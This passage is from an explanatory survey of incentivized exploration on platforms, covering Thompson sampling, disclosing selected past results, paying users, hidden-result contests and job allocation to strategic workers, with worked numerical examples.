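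The platform can avoid this slowdown by using Thompson sampling. For each user, the algorithm draws one possible set of values at random from the current beliefs and recommends the option that would be best if those values were correct. When the options are independent, users have good reason to follow these recommendations once the platform has enough results for every option, but those first results are difficult to get.

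*Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) extends this approach to options that share features. An option's value is a weighted sum of its d features, with unknown weights. Thompson sampling again works after a first stage, but the number of users needed for that stage can grow exponentially with d. If the number doubled with each feature, 30 features would require about a billion users.

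Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, find that the number of users needed depends on the shape of the set of options. If the set has corners, a user's favourite may be a corner, and a little new information won't change his mind. If the set is a ball, almost any new information shifts his favourite slightly. The platform can then learn a little about an unexplored direction from a tiny move in it, and what it learns justifies a move twice as large. Even if the first move is a billionth of the size needed, 30 doublings are enough. For a ball, the number of users grows only polynomially with d, provided that users' initial beliefs give every direction some chance of being good.

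Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes. A catalogue of separate products is not smooth, so the result seems more relevant to choices that vary continuously, such as the proportions of a mixture.

### Users who make a few choices in a row

Many people use a platform more than once. They might ask an AI system for several versions of a picture and keep the best, or shop at the same marketplace every day for a week. This gives them a reason to explore for their own benefit, and if many users each explore a little, together they might explore enough.

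Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show that a platform's rules usually do not take the place of a contract. Suppose one option is known to work 55% of the time, and a new option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A user with a single choice takes the familiar option. A user with two choices tries the new one first, because he can use it again if it works. This gives him 1.108 successes on average, compared with 1.10 from choosing the familiar option twice.

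If the first attempt at the new option fails, its estimated success rate drops to 33%. One success for the next user would raise it only to 50%, still below the old option's 55%, so a user who chooses only twice has no reason to try it again. About 10% of the time, the new option is better than the old one but users abandon it after this single failure.

Banihashem and colleagues study users who see all past results and choose between two uncertain options, with a small cost for each attempt. They prove that for any fixed number of choices per user, there is some chance that users give up on the better option for good. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users. This is true whether users care about their total, best or worst result. The lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks quickly as the number of choices per user grows, but the paper leaves open how quickly the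 actual chance falls.

There are exceptions. If each option always gives the same outcome and a user cares only about the better of his two outcomes, the first user tries both options and the problem is solved. Differences in taste can also help because they lead users to try different options, though Slivkins notes that the known results of this kind need strong assumptions.

### What if users don't trust the advice?

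Recommendations work only if users know the platform's policy, believe the platform will follow it, and draw the right conclusions from what they hear. The restaurant site would like to send the second diner to B every time, and he couldn't tell if it did. But if diners suspected this, they would learn nothing about A from the advice, and they would go to A. Slivkins adds that people may dislike being chosen for an experiment or may want evidence before they follow a recommendation.

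*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing users some past results instead of recommendations. Before the results exist, the platform decides which earlier users' results each newcomer will see, such as every fifth review or the first hundred. It therefore can't pick results to make a particular option look better.

In the simplest version, the platform divides some early users into separate groups and shows each user only the results from their own group. Most groups may settle on the same option, but a run of bad luck with it will lead some groups to try the other. If each group has a 10% chance of trying the other option often enough, the chance that at least one of 30 groups does is 96%. All later users see the results from every group and can choose well.

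This version has regret of about T^(2/3). Immorlica and colleagues reduce it to about √T by adding intermediate levels of users who see the results of some groups but not others. Users at these levels explore further when the options are hard to tell apart. Every user still sees a large part of the history.

Users need to understand only that they are seeing an unbiased sample, and they may interpret it with some optimism or pessimism. An outside auditor could also compare what different users saw. It would be much harder to check whether a complicated algorithm's recommendations were honest.

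However, the method depends on luck differing between groups. In the restaurant example, where a meal is worth the same to everyone, every group would discover that A is worth 1 and keep choosing it, whereas recommendations could still lead someone to try B. The regret also grows exponentially with the number of options, so the method suits choices among only a few. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) and *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) continue the effort to assume less about what users believe.

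### Paying users to explore

A platform can also tell users what it knows and pay them to try something else, an approach that Frazier, Kempe and colleagues studied in *Incentivizing Exploration* (2014). If the site reveals that A is worth 1, a discount of 0.6 is just enough to send the second diner to B. If it offers the discount in two thirds of these cases, he tries B as often as he would under recommendations, and the discounts cost the site 0.2 on average.

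This is also the difference between the second diner's 0.70 under full disclosure and his 0.50 under recommendations. Exploration involves the same loss under recommendations, but early users bear it instead of the platform.

Payments have other drawbacks. Mansour and colleagues point out that discounts attract customers who care most about price, and that paying patients to join a medical trial may appeal more to poorer people. The results may then be a poor guide for everyone else. Money also can't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial.

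Agrawal and Tulabandhula (2020), in *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments*, consider users with different needs. The platform publishes its current estimates and adds random discounts and surcharges to the options, which makes users' choices more varied. They prove that regret grows roughly as √T and argue that total payments grow at the same rate.

The argument about payments wrongly assumes that the payment on the option a user chooses averages zero, when users favour discounts and avoid surcharges. If a user is indifferent between two options and the platform lowers one price by 1 and raises the other by 1, he will always choose the discounted option. The platform's total payments could therefore grow in proportion to the number of users.

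The platform may not need to pay users. In Agrawal and Tulabandhula's tests on real data, the platform did well by letting users choose what looked best. Paying them was consistently better only on some artificial datasets.

### Contests that hide results

Contributors to a platform can also discourage one another. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. In such a contest, nobody knows at the start whether the goal is achievable, and each contestant's failure gives the others more reason to doubt that it is.

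Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study how an organiser with a fixed prize should run a contest when she needs only one success. They find that sharing the prize and keeping successes secret can work better than a public race, in which the first to succeed wins everything and the organiser announces each success at once. They also prove that neither change helps by itself. Sharing the prize makes success less valuable, and secrecy makes contestants worry that someone has already won.

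They explain why with an example in which two contestants can each make one attempt per period, for two periods. The table applies their formulas to a prize of $40, an attempt that costs $6, and an innovation that is feasible with probability 0.8. It shows what a contestant expects to win from a second attempt if his first failed and he thinks his rival will also keep trying. In the public contests, he knows that his rival failed too.

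| Contest | If an attempt at a feasible innovation succeeds 80% of the time | If it succeeds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all | $2.65 | $6.06 |
| Public, shared prize | $2.65 | $6.06 |
| Hidden, winner takes all | $1.71 | $4.92 |
| Hidden, shared prize | $7.40 | $5.86 |

When an attempt at a feasible innovation usually succeeds, two failures are strong evidence that the innovation is impossible. In a public race, contestants who see both attempts fail put the chance that it is feasible at only 14% and give up. If the organiser hides the results, a contestant who has failed thinks there is a 36% chance that his rival succeeded. If the rival did succeed, the innovation is feasible, and with a shared prize the contestant can still win $20. This possibility is worth $5.69 to him, most of the $7.40. Both contestants therefore try again, and the overall chance of a success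 rises from 77% to 80%.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015), in an earlier version of *Contests for Experimentation*, explain why secrecy works only if the contestants share the prize. When the winner takes all, a second attempt can win only if the rival has failed. A contestant therefore assumes this when deciding whether to try again, and the chance that the rival succeeded doesn't encourage him. Sharing the prize doesn't help if successes are public, because it then changes what contestants do in the second period only after someone has succeeded, when the organiser no longer needs their effort.

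When success is harder, two failures are weaker evidence that the innovation is infeasible, and the public race does slightly better. If everyone knows that the innovation is feasible, the public race does at least as well as any other design, because failures then give no one a reason to doubt feasibility.

For larger contests, Halac and colleagues consider a broad class of designs that never pay less for an earlier success than for a later one. In the best of these, the organiser splits the prize equally and says nothing until a certain number of contestants have succeeded. Adding contestants can make a success more likely, even though they are all equally able.

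*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested the four contests with 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage, using the same prize, cost and odds of feasibility as in the table. An attempt meant drawing a poker chip from a bag, and a green chip won, but the bag might contain no green chips. Each participant faced every type of contest and was paid for one of 25 decisions, chosen at random.

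Hidden contests encouraged more innovation than public ones under both ways of awarding the prize, and the hidden contest with a shared prize did best. The theory correctly predicts that this contest can beat the public race, but it does not predict that the hidden winner-takes-all contest would also beat it. Secrecy may be useful more often than the theory implies, though contestants who spend months on a real project may react differently from people drawing chips.

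### Future work as a reward

A platform that assigns jobs can reward good work with more jobs. Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, treat each worker as an option in a bandit problem. In each round the platform gives one worker a job and sees the quality of the result. The worker can improve the quality with extra effort or save effort by letting it drop. He wants as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible.

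Suppose each job is worth 1 to a worker. Two workers would normally produce work of quality 0.6, but each can raise it to 0.9 at a cost of 0.3 per job. If both always do their best, they split 1,000 jobs and each earns about 350 after costs, or 0.7 per job. A worker who makes no extra effort earns 1 per job, so he needs more than 350 jobs to come out ahead. An algorithm that quickly moves jobs to whoever delivers better results won't give him that many.

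Esmaeili and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, algorithms with this property make it an equilibrium for the best workers to deliver their highest quality. One such algorithm is UCB, which the earlier learning principal used to compare shares. The platform is also protected if workers behave unpredictably. As long as at least one worker is honest, the platform's average result will eventually be about as good as the best honest worker's normal quality, which is 0.6 if that worker is one of these two.

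The main version of the result assumes that at least two workers can reach the highest quality. If only one could reach 0.9, he would have little reason to do much better than the next-best worker. It also assumes that everyone knows what the highest quality is, as with a five-star rating. When nobody knows, the platform can add a stage based on a second-price auction, in which workers show how well they can perform.

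Secrecy is useful here too. Each worker sees only his own jobs and results. Esmaeili and colleagues contrast this with a model by Braverman and colleagues (2019), in which workers can tacitly agree to keep almost all the value for themselves.

The same reasoning applies to sellers and creators, who get more customers when they rank higher. But the quality of a video or product listing is usually fixed once it is online. Ghosh and Hummel (2013) study contributors who choose the quality of their content once, at the start, so only the prospect of future exposure can motivate them. If a platform shows mostly established favourites, newcomers have little reason to make something good, because few people will see it. Giving them some early exposure lets the platform learn about their work and gives them a reason to do it well.

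The support for such exposure rules here is theoretical, since the experiment with poker chips tested contests rather than rankings. The proofs also assume that participants understand how the platform allocates attention, which few real platforms fully disclose.

Participants may also try to manipulate the rules. A seller can buy fake reviews, for instance. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2020) found that UCB and other standard algorithms withstand such deception if its total amount grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A seller might also list the same product several times to get several trials from a platform that gives every new listing one.
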